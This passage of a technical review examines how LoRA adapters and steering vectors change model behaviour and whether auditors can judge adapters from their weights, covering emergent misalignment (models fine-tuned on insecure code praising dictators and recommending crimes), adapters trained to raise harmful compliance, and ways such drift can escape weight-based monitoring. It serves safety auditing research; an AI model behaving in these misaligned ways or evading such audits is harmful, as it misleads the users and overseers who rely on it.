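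Another test used models fine-tuned on school mathematics, which had learned never to refuse such problems. The researchers tried to restore refusals using only examples of extremely harmful requests, then tested the models on harmful questions phrased as mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals, but activation steering from the same examples did not.

Fierro and Roger also used weight directions to monitor fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. With a few exceptions, updates from datasets that cause it had higher cosines with an "evil" weight direction than updates from control datasets. This check doesn't require a prompt on which the model misbehaves, so it might catch behaviour that testing misses. They call the evidence preliminary. The check also needs a reference direction for the right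 trait, and it ranks updates without showing what any of them does to the activations.

### Does the advantage come from the weights or from the training?

The comparison between w and activation steering varies how the change was obtained as well as whether it applies to weights or activations. Fierro and Roger obtained w by gradient descent, but they took their steering vectors from the average activations that accompany a trait. Defenders of the constant-push view can reply that a trained steering vector might have done as well as w, since trained vectors far outperformed extracted ones in Gröger and colleagues' experiments.

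*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* shows how much the method of finding a vector can matter in image generators. The researchers took six image models that others had improved with reinforcement learning and looked for fixed vectors that would reproduce the improvement in the base models. Averaging the activation shifts gave vectors that recovered between 12% and 79% of the gain in reward. Vectors in the same positions, trained to make the base model's output match the tuned model's, recovered between 90% and 96%. For a model tuned to render text in images, the averaged vectors differed from the trained ones in direction as well as length. The part of the trained vectors perpendicular to the averaged ones kept 96% of the trained vectors' gain.

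The trained vectors also worked through attention. When the researchers made the image tokens attend to the unsteered model's text keys and values, most of the gain disappeared on the two rewards they examined. The same replacement removed most of the gain in the models tuned with reinforcement learning. In these cases, the constant vectors and the weight updates both affected the image mainly through its attention to the text. The vectors had some flexibility, since the researchers used separate ones for each block, for text and image tokens, and for early and late steps of image generation.

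A fixed vector made by averaging sometimes works. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) took the average difference in activations between a fine-tuned and a base Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that contained no misleading cue. Adding this vector to the base model at one layer raised the rate at which the model followed misleading cues from 0.18 to 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the layer. A random vector of about the same length had no effect. The vector came from prompts without cues, so the base model must already have had the means to respond to cues.

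The forum post *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* reports an experiment with 48 rank-2 adapters, about a quarter of which corresponded to clear vectors obtained by averaging. At least one other adapter had an interpretable behaviour but did not reduce to such a vector. Its matrix may do something no vector can, or averaging may have missed a good vector.

A bias-only control separates the two explanations. It involves training only constants, one set on each of the two opposed datasets, then subtracting one set from the other and adding the difference to the model. This keeps the data and training method used for w but removes the dependence on the input. If the constants generalise as well as w, the advantage over extracted vectors comes from training. If they generalise clearly worse, the advantage probably comes from the input-specific component of the update.

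This test is fair only if the constants are in the right place. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out that a bias inside a block affects the stream only through the functions that follow it, so its gradients differ from those of a vector added to the stream. If such a bias failed, that would not show that every fixed vector fails. A bias on an output or down matrix avoids the problem because it writes directly to the stream.

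Experiments on mathematical reasoning come close to this control. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains one vector after each layer of four Qwen and Llama models and compares the result with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* reports that vectors trained with a mathematics reward match or nearly match full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. This favours the training explanation, but the base model may already have the mathematical skills, whereas the sycophancy tests required generalisation to unfamiliar questions.

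### One equation for three kinds of edit

*Why Steering Works* compares vectors and weight updates trained with the same objectives. It treats fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as versions of one "dynamic weight update",

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb),

where h is a layer's input, h′ is its output, and m₁ and m₂ set the strength. The table shows the results of standard fine-tuning on example answers, with each edit at a single layer. The psychopathy test measures accuracy in classifying personality tendencies. A language model scored power-seeking from 0 to 4, and the concept score, from 0 to 2, combines expression of the concept with fluency and obedience to the instruction.

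| Model and edit | Psychopathy | Power-seeking | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, no edit | 50% | 1.87 | 0.50 |
| Averaged vector | 53% | 2.95 | 1.06 |
| Trained vector | 97% | 3.30 | 1.45 |
| LoRA | 100% | 3.41 | 1.52 |
| Full update of the down matrix | 100% | 3.50 | 1.45 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no edit | 50% | 2.24 | 0.47 |
| Averaged vector | 55% | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| Trained vector | 97% | 3.58 | 1.58 |
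| LoRA | 99% | 3.05 | 1.32 |
| Full update of the down matrix | 97% | 3.53 | 1.13 |

Training the vector closed most of the gap between it and LoRA on Gemma, and on Qwen the trained vector beat LoRA on two of the three tests. The averaged vector barely changed the psychopathy score on either model. Comparing LoRA only with averaged vectors would have shown a large advantage for weight updates, most of which disappears when the vector is trained too. The concept test had only 80 items per model, so small differences on it mean little.

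The researchers also varied the strength of each edit. They measured preference, the log of the ratio between the model's probability for an answer with the target concept and its probability for a matched answer without it, and utility, which reflects the total probability of the two answers. For every kind of edit, preference first changed almost linearly with strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. To explain this, they propose that a strong edit pushes activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle. The proposed curves fitted most of the data closely (R² above 0.95), but the preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

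The equation and the matching curves do not make the edits equivalent. LoRA's ΔWh changes with h, while a steering vector's Δb is fixed, and two edits can produce the same preference score through different activations. The experiments also leave out the cases where the workshop theorem predicts the largest difference. The LoRA and full updates changed only one layer's down matrix, so they could not alter that layer's queries or keys. The test items came from the same datasets as the training examples, whereas Fierro and Roger found that weight updates had the advantage on questions unlike those in training. For the reply to succeed in general, trained vectors would have to match weight updates on such questions and match adapters that change attention.

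## Disputed point: do adapters with similar weights shift activations alike?

If adapters with similar weights had similar effects, an auditor could judge an unfamiliar adapter by the tested adapters whose weights are closest to its own. Similar weights don't guarantee similar effects, because cosine similarity between weights ignores both the inputs a matrix receives and the layers that process its output. Experiments on trained adapters have had mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

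### Directions and arrangements

Researchers sometimes compare an adapter's weights with its activation shift to see whether the two point the same way. This requires vectors in a common space. A flattened weight update has far more entries than a shift, so their cosine similarity is undefined, but researchers can compare the shift with the directions in which an output or down-projection matrix writes. Reports that singular vectors hardly align with probes (directions fitted to detect a property in the activations) are based on this kind of comparison.

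Whether adapters with similar weights also shift activations similarly is a separate question, which can be tested without a common space. The test computes the cosine between the weight updates for every pair of adapters, does the same for their activation shifts, and correlates the two sets of cosines to get the arrangement similarity. For example, if three adapters have pairwise weight cosines of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2, and their shifts have cosines of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for the same pairs, the correlation is above 0.99. Rotating all three shifts together would change their directions but not the correlation. So even with a perfect arrangement similarity, an auditor can't determine the direction of a shift without already knowing the shifts of some other adapters.

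### The comparison of 134 personality adapters

The most direct test comes from the project that trained 134 personality adapters for Qwen3.5-4B. Its record, the persona-curvature wiki (2026), is self-published and not peer reviewed. Claude, Anthropic's language model, compiled the wiki from the project's code, results and chat transcripts. Its figures therefore deserve less trust than those of a reviewed study, although readers can trace most of them to a named file.

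The project trained each adapter to prefer replies that fitted a short constitution for one trait. According to the persona-curvature wiki's *Activation-space analyses*, it then asked each adapted model the same 64 questions without a system prompt and capped each answer at 96 tokens. At each layer, it averaged the residual stream over the answer tokens and subtracted the base model's average over its own answers, which gave one vector per adapter. The project chose in advance to report layer 16 of 32.

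Next it centred both sets of vectors by subtracting the average of all 134 shifts from each shift and the average of all 134 weight updates from each update. Without this step, anything all the adapters had in common would have raised every cosine. Finally, it computed the cosines for all 8,911 pairs in each set and correlated the two tables. The persona-curvature wiki's *What the adapters do to activations* gives an arrangement similarity of 0.865.

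For comparison, the project also gave the unmodified model each constitution as a system prompt and measured the resulting shifts. The prompts' shifts had an arrangement similarity of 0.781 with the adapters' shifts and 0.737 with the adapters' weights. The adapters' shifts were arranged more like the adapters' weights than like the shifts from prompts describing the same traits. This order held at every layer.

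These measurements are not strictly activation shifts, because each model wrote its own answers. A model with a "rude" adapter writes rude words, which produce different activations even in the base model. The question's tokens avoid this problem because they are the same for every model. On those tokens, the adapters' shifts were only about a quarter as long as the prompts' shifts, but their arrangement similarity with the weights was 0.917. This is the project's best evidence that the match doesn't come from the generated text. The smaller shifts may also have contributed to the match, since the first-order approximation is most accurate for small changes. The similarity with the prompts' shifts fell to 0.415.

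### What the common component hides

An adapter's shift and a prompt's shift are both residual-stream vectors, so the project could compare them directly. At layer 16, an adapter's shift had an average cosine of 0.60 with the shift from its own trait's prompt and 0.34 with the shifts from other traits' prompts. Much of the movement was therefore common to all traits. (This common component is an average over adapters, unlike the shared component of a single adapter.)

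Ignoring the common component once led the project to a wrong conclusion. The project combined 16 adapters with 16 constitutions to see which had more influence when they conflicted. In 16 of 22 conflicts, the raw shift was closer to the prompt's shift than to the adapter's, which suggested that prompts override training. According to the persona-curvature wiki's *Adapter x constitution, 16 x 16*, this was because the common component was closer to the prompts' raw vectors. After the project subtracted it, the shift was closer to the prompt's in 8 of the 22 conflicts.

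Centring, however, removes part of each adapter's effect, so the figure of 0.865 describes only how the adapters differ from their average. Averaging over 64 questions also hides whether two neighbouring adapters shift activations alike on any given question.

### Do the weights and the shifts both follow the training data?

Weights and shifts might have similar arrangements simply because both depend on the training text. Adapters for "kind" and "warm" learn from similar replies, so their weights and their effects should both be similar. The shifts from prompts involve no training, yet their arrangement still had a similarity of 0.737 with that of the weights, which partly supports this explanation.

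The three published correlations give a rough partial correlation of 0.69 between the weights and the adapters' shifts, holding the arrangement of the prompts' shifts constant. The constitutions therefore don't explain the whole match. But they are an imperfect measure of how similar the training data were, and a better measure might explain more, since on a smaller model the training text was at least as informative about the traits as the weights were.

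In a control experiment in the persona-curvature wiki's *The null control arms*, adapters trained on coherent preference pairs with the wrong trait labels produced the same low-dimensional structure in the weights as those with the right labels, so the general shape of the collection means little. Preference training seems to create that structure, and the trait determines where in it each adapter lands. Arrangement similarity is a stricter test because it compares the same pairs of adapters in both weights and activations.

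The conditions were also favourable, because the 64 questions came from the pool used to train every adapter, and all the adapters came from one base model and one training method. The persona-curvature wiki's *Activation-space analyses* lists the lack of questions from outside that pool as a limitation. The shifts from one half of the questions had a median cosine of 0.961 with those from the other half, but this only shows that the measurement is stable within the pool.

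### Why the starting point matters

All 134 adapters started from the same random matrix A. Training changed A by only about 1.5% of its norm, according to *Weight-space geometry*. For a given input z, every adapter therefore computes nearly the same 64 numbers, Az, and the adapters differ almost entirely in B. In the formula for output similarity, A₂ΣA₁ᵀ becomes AΣAᵀ for every pair. Σ still gives some of the 64 numbers more influence than others, but all the adapters use nearly the same parts of the input, so the 0.865 comes from an unusually easy case.

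Adapters that the project trained for the same trait from different starting points have nearly perpendicular updates. This is weak evidence about their effects, because a simplified calculation shows that two adapters with almost unrelated weights can push the activations in exactly the same direction. Suppose the input is always z and training pushes the matrix's output in the direction g. If A stays fixed, gradient descent makes B proportional to g(Az)ᵀ, so the update is a multiple of g(Az)ᵀA. Its output on z is a positive multiple of g, whatever A is. But the weight cosine between two such updates is the cosine between AᵀAz and the corresponding vector for the other A. For random matrices, this is about r/d, the rank divided by the input width, which here is 64/2,560, or 0.025.

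Real training uses many inputs, so the shifts would agree less closely than in this calculation. The project measured a cosine of 0.018, somewhat below 0.025, perhaps because the down matrices have wider inputs and therefore a smaller r/d.

The *Geometry* page of Personality in weight space reports that the low cosines were still enough to match each of 40 traits to its own adapter from the other starting point. Cosines between adapters from different starting points also had a correlation above 0.99 with the cosines within a single run. A cosine of 0.3 within a run would correspond to about 0.005 between runs, so an auditor who took every cosine below 0.1 as evidence that the adapters were unrelated would miss all of these relationships.

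To avoid this mistake, the project measures how far a new adapter's A lies from the common starting point before interpreting any cosine. This distance, divided by the length of the starting matrix, is normally 0.0146, according to the persona-curvature wiki's *Alignment-relevant traits in the geometry*. The analysis program rejects adapters above 0.2. An adapter with an unrelated starting point would have a value near 1.

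### A second set of adapters for the same traits

The second stage of the project's training provides a harder test of the arrangement. It trained another adapter for each trait, on text the first-stage model had written about itself. These adapters all started from the same random A, which differed from the one used in the first stage. The persona-curvature wiki's *Stage-two geometry* gives a cosine of 0.000 between the first-stage and second-stage adapters for the same trait, and a correlation of 0.79 between the two stages' tables of weight cosines over 45 traits. It also notes that no data file stores either number.

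Both results can be true. For example, two adapters in one run could have the updates (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), while their counterparts in another run have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6). Any two adapters from different runs then have a cosine of zero, but the two adapters within each run have a cosine of 0.8.

A later analysis, the persona-curvature wiki's *Structure of the stage-two adapter space*, covers all 134 traits and has better records. It reports an average cosine of 0.0002 between adapters for the same trait and a correlation of 0.812 between the centred tables. But traits differed much less in the second stage. The centred cosines varied only about a quarter as much, and the cosine between adapters for opposite traits rose from −0.08 to +0.12. The correlation can be high despite this change because it doesn't depend on the scale of the cosines.

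The second stage used a different training method, so its result covers more than a change of seed. But its text came from models that already had the traits, so the two sets are not independent. The project measured activations only for first-stage adapters, which all shared one A. It therefore provides no evidence on whether two separately initialised, nearly perpendicular adapters for one trait shift the activations alike.

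Gröger and colleagues found partial agreement between LoRA adapters and fixed vectors trained on the same tasks. This suggests that two adapters with similar weights could shift activations alike, although fixed vectors have no weight update to compare with a LoRA's. But training on the same task doesn't make adapters interchangeable. In the peer-reviewed study *SeedLoRA*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA adapters trained on one task from different seeds often had complementary strengths.

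### Adapters whose weights did not cluster

Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) got a much less favourable result for weights in *Delta Activations*. They trained 15 adapters on each of three base models, three for each of five subjects: law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and coding. Adapters for the same subject were trained on separate sets of 3,000 examples. They then tested whether different descriptions of the adapters grouped them by subject.

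Separation between subjects was measured with the silhouette score, which compares an adapter's average distance to others on the same subject with its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is 1 when the groups are perfectly separated and negative when adapters tend to be closer to another group than to their own. Activation shifts were measured at the last token and last layer, then averaged over five generic prompts.

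| Description of the adapter | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened adapter weights | −0.035 | −0.060 | −0.034 |
| Positions of the largest weight changes | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.229 |
| Embedding of the generated text | 0.221 | −0.053 | 0.096 |
| Average activation shift | 0.645 | 0.545 | 0.653 |

Xu and colleagues must have flattened the factors A and B, not their product, because the flattened vectors had only about 20 million entries and the full updates to these models would have billions. The factors aren't unique, and the entries of A consist mostly of their random starting values. Adapters with similar effects could therefore appear to have unrelated weights, as they did here, even if their updates were similar. The measure in the second row of the table supports this explanation. It also uses only the weights, but it records which entries of the full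 model changed most, and it grouped the adapters modestly well on all three models.

The activation shifts also depended on the prompts. The average score fell from 0.61 with generic instructions to 0.44 with encyclopedia text and 0.42 with prompts about particular subjects. It was only 0.22 when the researchers used the first token instead of the last. Two adapters can therefore be neighbours on one set of inputs and not on another, as we would expect from the role of Σ in the output formula.

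### Convergence in emergent misalignment

The evidence from emergent misalignment starts from the activations. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

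In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and showed that a single rank-one adapter could be enough. Soligo and colleagues studied a model with nine rank-one adapters in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to the summary of their result in Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), separately fine-tuned models had similar activation directions for misalignment, and interventions based on these directions suppressed misaligned behaviour across models.

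Two rank-one adapters on down matrices write along nearly the same line if their write directions b are similar. But their shifts can converge in later layers even if the b's are perpendicular. For example, suppose one adapter writes (1, 0, 0) and another writes (0, 1, 0), and a frozen block then adds three times the sum of the first two coordinates to the third. The shifts become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.9.

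Nadaf measured how the three adapters that Turner and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct shift its activations, then removed one direction common to the shifts. The similarity between the shifts still averaged 0.90 and stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 over 24 layers, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Three adapters are too few to test arrangement, but training on quite different subjects clearly moved the activations in nearly the same direction.

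Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from the unmodified model by having it process identical replies under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. In the published adapters, only 0.3% of the weight change, by squared norm, lay along these directions, no more than would lie along a random set of the same size. Yet adding the leading direction at each of three layers of the unmodified model caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

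The training experiments support the same conclusion. When Nadaf removed the directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. When Nadaf instead prevented the output and down matrices from learning to write along the directions, the share was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This is probably because the update writes elsewhere and the frozen layers carry its effect into the shared directions. If so, an auditor who searched the adapter's write directions for the misalignment direction would find nothing unusual.

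This explanation needs more support. The two interventions used different sets of trained matrices, so they differ in more than where they were applied. Removing the directions from the stream also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have removed a broader ability to play a bad character. Nadaf's study is also a preprint that covers only one model.

The weights of misaligned adapters have something in common. Nadaf built a subspace of weight space from the three published updates and found that a fine-tuned model's update was about a hundred times more concentrated there than expected by chance. When Nadaf prevented training from writing into this subspace, the model's relative preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. The evidence for this effect was borderline after related prompts were grouped (p = 0.052). Nobody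 has measured how this weight subspace relates to the activation directions.

Haseeb and Tahir looked for convergence in particular components. They trained three rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one for each of the same three subjects (medicine, finance and sports), and ranked attention heads by how far each moved the base model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for every adapter. Replacing the contributions of an adapter's top five heads with the base model's reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much smaller effects. Swapping the three shared heads' contributions between adapters restored between 59% and 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

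The tests used only nine prompts, and adapters that share important heads don't necessarily share weight changes. A head's contribution also depends on the activations that reach it, so a head can become important because the adapter changed an earlier layer, even if the adapter hardly changed the head itself.

The misalignment and personality results are compatible. The personality project subtracted what its adapters had in common and studied the differences, whereas the misalignment studies mainly examine what adapters share. If a collection contained only misaligned adapters, centring would remove much of the direction they share.

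### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would give each adapter its own random A. Existing comparisons of personality adapters used sets with a common A, but public collections contain adapters with different starting points, ranks and training methods. The test should therefore include preference training, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers and full fine-tuning, and repeat several tasks under each method. It should also measure how similar the training texts are, to separate information in the weights from information in the data.

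Researchers could then compute the plain weight cosines from the products BA, and a second set of similarities with Σ inserted between the read directions. They should estimate Σ from one collection of text and measure every model's shifts on the same second collection, which no adapter was trained on. Comparing the shifts on each input, as well as on average, would show whether adapters with similar weights also have similar input-specific components.

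If the plain cosines predicted the shifts across different starting points and methods, an auditor could find an adapter's neighbours from the files alone. The simplified calculation suggests that the Σ-weighted cosine should predict them better, because it can be high for two adapters whose weights are nearly perpendicular but whose outputs match on the inputs that actually occur. To compute it, an auditor would need a sample of text and the base model, but would not have to run each adapter. If it predicted the shifts at the edited matrices but not a few layers later, the frozen layers would be the likely cause, as Nadaf's results suggest for misalignment.

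## Disputed point: do size and spectrum predict the behaviour?

Calculating an update's size and singular values takes little computation and requires no text, second adapter or shared starting point. If these values predicted behaviour, an auditor could screen a whole download site from the files. But they reduce millions of weights to a few numbers, so adapters with quite different effects may have the same values.

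The most direct test is Paul's (2026) *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul, an independent researcher, wrote down the hypotheses and success criteria before making any adapters, and did the same for the behavioural tests before running them.

### The 38 adapters

All the adapters have rank 8 and change the query and value matrices in the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Most were trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the better of two replies, judging either helpfulness or harmlessness.

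Ten "healthy" adapters learned to reproduce the chosen replies by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Fourteen learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises a model's probability of one reply relative to another. For these, Paul inverted the preferences, so eight learned to prefer the more harmful reply and six the less helpful one. They trained for 50 to 2,000 steps. Another ten were not trained. Instead, Paul computed activation differences between contrasting examples and wrote them directly into LoRA matrices, aiming to weaken refusals in six adapters and produce sycophancy in four. The last four came from a pilot study.

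For each adapted matrix, Paul computed three kinds of features:

- size, including the Frobenius norm and the largest singular values
- shape, including stable rank and effective rank
- direction, meaning the cosines between the main write directions and those of an average healthy adapter

Effective rank also measures how evenly the singular values are spread. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. Singular values of 4 and 3 give an effective rank of 1.98, and values of 4 and 0.4 give 1.36.

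A logistic regression then learned to separate the groups. Paul reports its performance as AUC, the probability that a random adapter from one group scores higher than a random adapter from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The classifier's AUC was 1.00 for separating healthy from drifted adapters and for all six comparisons between pairs of groups.

### Training method or training objective?

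The healthy and drifted adapters differ in training method as well as in what they learned. The table shows the number of trained adapters in the study for each combination, excluding the pilot.

| Method | Original preferences | Inverted preferences |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10 | 0 |
| DPO | 0 | 14 |

A classifier that recognised only DPO would separate these groups perfectly. Without DPO adapters trained on the original preferences, nobody can tell whether Paul's classifier detects harmful training or just DPO.

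The pilot study suggests that overall size and spectrum did not distinguish the drifted adapters from the healthy ones. After 600 steps of DPO, when their behaviour differed most, the drifted adapters' norm, stable rank and effective rank were all within 4% of the healthy average. The classifier still identified them because it used the pattern across layers. In the main study, the coefficients of direction features were about 30 times as large as those of size features and ten times as large as those of shape features, though this comparison is fair only if Paul first put the features on a common scale.

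The two groups of DPO adapters differ only in which preferences Paul inverted, so comparing them avoids confusing method with objective. The AUC was again 1.00, but the test set contained only five adapters, three from one group and two from the other, and a random ordering would separate them perfectly one time in ten. Paul also reports an AUC of 0.50 from the query updates alone and 0.83 from the value updates alone, and concludes that query updates show that something changed while value updates show what changed. These AUCs correspond to ranking three and five of the six cross-group pairs correctly, a difference of only two pairs.

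The test adapters were also not very independent of the training adapters. The DPO adapters shared a random seed, and each group apparently used a single set of 200 examples. At eight examples per step, 2,000 steps would go through that set 80 times. An adapter trained for 1,000 steps is then probably very similar to one trained for 600, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The classifier may have learned to recognise two particular sets of examples. The same doubt applies to a principal component analysis of the full DPO updates, whose leading component separated the two objectives perfectly and had almost no correlation with training length.

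### Drift scores and harmful compliance

Paul measured behaviour by giving the adapted models 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark and checking their replies with Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small safety classifier. On average, models with healthy adapters complied with 11.2% of the instructions, those with inverted helpfulness preferences with 15.3%, and those with inverted harmlessness preferences with 26.6%. Across these 24 adapters, compliance had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the classifier's drift score.

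This correlation is weak evidence that the score measures severity, because nearly all the scores were close to 0.001 or 0.999. If every DPO adapter complied more often than every healthy one, a detector that could output only "healthy" or "drifted" would have a rank correlation of 0.85 with compliance. A value of 0.72 is therefore possible without any information about which drifted adapters are worse, and Paul acknowledges that it mainly reflects the boundary between the groups. The score also failed to distinguish harmful drift from other drift. The adapters with inverted helpfulness preferences also got scores near 0.999, but they complied only slightly more often than the healthy ones. They may have become less helpful, which HEx-PHI doesn't measure.

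Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the Frobenius norm predicted compliance much better, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. Paul labels this result exploratory. In the pilot, norms rose steadily with training length. In the main study, compliance also rose with length, then levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Its rank correlation with length was 0.9856, which is the value for six points in perfect order with two tied. The norm's correlation with compliance therefore probably reflects training length.

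An auditor could still use the norm, because an adapter file may not record how long the adapter trained. But the auditor would first have to know the training objective, because the correlation between training length and harmful compliance was only 0.37 for the adapters with inverted helpfulness preferences. The learning rate and LoRA settings would also have to match those of the reference adapters, since they affect the norm.

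Baines and colleagues provide better evidence that size affects severity, because they scaled personality adapters and changed nothing else. Both results support predictions of severity among adapters made with the same base model, objective, method and settings.

### The failure on untrained adapters

Paul also tested the classifier on the adapters made from activation differences. It gave them all lower drift scores than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. Paul concludes that the two methods change the weights in opposite directions relative to the healthy average.

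The AUC doesn't show that the untrained adapters lie on the opposite side of the healthy adapters from the DPO adapters. A classifier that scored healthy adapters 0.001, untrained ones 0.5 and DPO ones 0.999 would put the untrained adapters between the other two groups and still have an AUC of zero in this comparison. Showing which side they lie on would require comparing them with the healthy adapters.

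The untrained adapters also made the model produce incoherent text at every strength. Llama Guard classified 99.4% of this text as unsafe, but GPT-4o, acting as a second judge, found none of 300 replies harmful. Paul rightly left these adapters out of the correlation of 0.72 and says the breakdown may have caused the detector's failure. The failure shows that a detector trained on one kind of adapter can miss a very different kind, but not how well this detector would do on working adapters made by another method.

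### The cosine between weights and activations

Paul also reports that linear probes trained on the models' activations identified the training objective with perfect accuracy at every layer. Paul compared each probe's normal vector (the direction along which it separates the classes) with the write directions of the updates at the same layer. The largest absolute cosine was about 0.098, and the mean "alignment ratio" was 0.015. Paul takes this to mean that the geometries of the weights and activations are nearly independent, and that monitors based on one are unlikely to miss the same things as monitors based on the other.

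However, query and value updates don't write into the residual stream, so these cosines have no meaning. In Llama-3.2-3B, the stream and the query space both have 3,072 dimensions, but the value space has only 1,024. Paul's own figure for the length of a flattened adapter, about 352 million entries, confirms these sizes:

28 × (3,072 × 3,072 + 1,024 × 3,072) = 352,321,536.

The cosine between a vector with 1,024 entries and one with 3,072 is undefined, so Paul must have left out the value updates or changed their number of entries.

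The values are also close to what unrelated vectors would give. The absolute cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.0144 for 3,072 dimensions. If the alignment ratio is an average absolute cosine, then 0.015 is about what chance would give. The maximum is somewhat higher than chance, since 28 layers, 38 adapters and eight singular vectors allow at most 8,512 comparisons, and the largest of that many random cosines would be about 0.07. But a comparison across two spaces would give values near chance even if the updates fully determined the activation shifts, so neither figure shows that the two geometries are unrelated.

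A fair comparison would first use the output matrix to convert the value updates' write directions to residual-stream vectors. It would also use the average activation shift instead of a probe's normal, because a probe gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Suppose the means of two classes differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 1 along the first coordinate and 100 along the second. The best linear classifier has a normal proportional to (1, 0.01), whose cosine with the difference in means is only 0.71.

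### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) get more information from the spectrum by comparing the fine-tuned matrix with the original. They take the SVD of both and compare each of the fine-tuned matrix's leading singular vectors, usually the top ten, with all the original ones. If a vector's cosine with every original vector is below a threshold such as 0.5, they call it an intruder dimension.

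In high dimensions, a vector can be nearly perpendicular to every member of a set that spans the space. For example, in 100 dimensions, the unit vector v whose entries are all 0.1 has a cosine of 0.1 with each coordinate axis. Adding 50vvᵀ to a diagonal matrix with singular values between 1 and 3, whose singular vectors are the axes, gives a matrix whose top singular vector is almost exactly v. This top singular vector is an intruder dimension because it is nearly perpendicular to all the original singular vectors.

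Shuttleworth and colleagues examined published versions of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B, as well as RoBERTa-base, a small language model that they fine-tuned on six classification tasks. LoRA models had many intruder dimensions, except at very high ranks, and fully fine-tuned models had almost none. On RoBERTa, they varied the learning rate of a rank-8 adapter and counted intruder dimensions after each pass through the data. The count had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, which they measured as loss on text similar to the pretraining data. For LLaMA2-7B the correlation was 0.59. The count was not statistically significantly correlated with accuracy on the new task in either model.

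To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, they multiplied the top intruder dimension in each matrix by a factor λ and left the rest of the matrix unchanged. The table shows selected results as percentage changes from the unmodified adapter.

| Model and task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
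| RoBERTa, textual entailment | 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |

Mildly scaling down intruder dimensions reduced forgetting with little loss of accuracy. Stronger scaling sometimes reduced accuracy a lot, so intruder dimensions can also carry part of what the adapter learned. Forgetting increased when Shuttleworth and colleagues instead scaled down a neighbouring singular vector from the original matrix, which rules out the explanation that shrinking any large singular vector helps. This test does not show whether shrinking the whole adapter by an equal amount would have worked as well, since reducing an intruder dimension also reduces the update.

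### How strong an update has to be

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, replicated the finding on newer models and worked out when intruder dimensions should appear. They assume that the update's main directions are random relative to the original matrix W. For a square matrix, the critical strength is then

θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all the singular values σᵢ of W,

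and z lies just above the largest singular value. If an adapter's update has the largest singular value σ₁(ΔW), an intruder dimension should appear when one multiplies the update by more than

t* = θ/σ₁(ΔW).

For example, suppose a large matrix W has half its singular values near 0, half near 8 and a few reaching up to 10. If we ignore those few, φ(10) is ½ × 10/36 + ½ × 10/100, or about 0.19, so θ is about 5.3. An update whose largest singular value is 2 would create an intruder dimension at about 2.6 times its normal strength. Shuttleworth and colleagues' rougher condition, that the update's largest singular value must exceed that of W, would give a factor of 5.

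Across 18 adapters on seven models, the formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of cases. Assigning each matrix its adapter's median threshold does about as well, at 83%, though finding the median requires measuring the thresholds first. The formula was more useful for ranking matrices and for identifying which ones had intruder dimensions at normal strength, with an average AUC of 0.89. It did about as well on six adapters that other people had trained.

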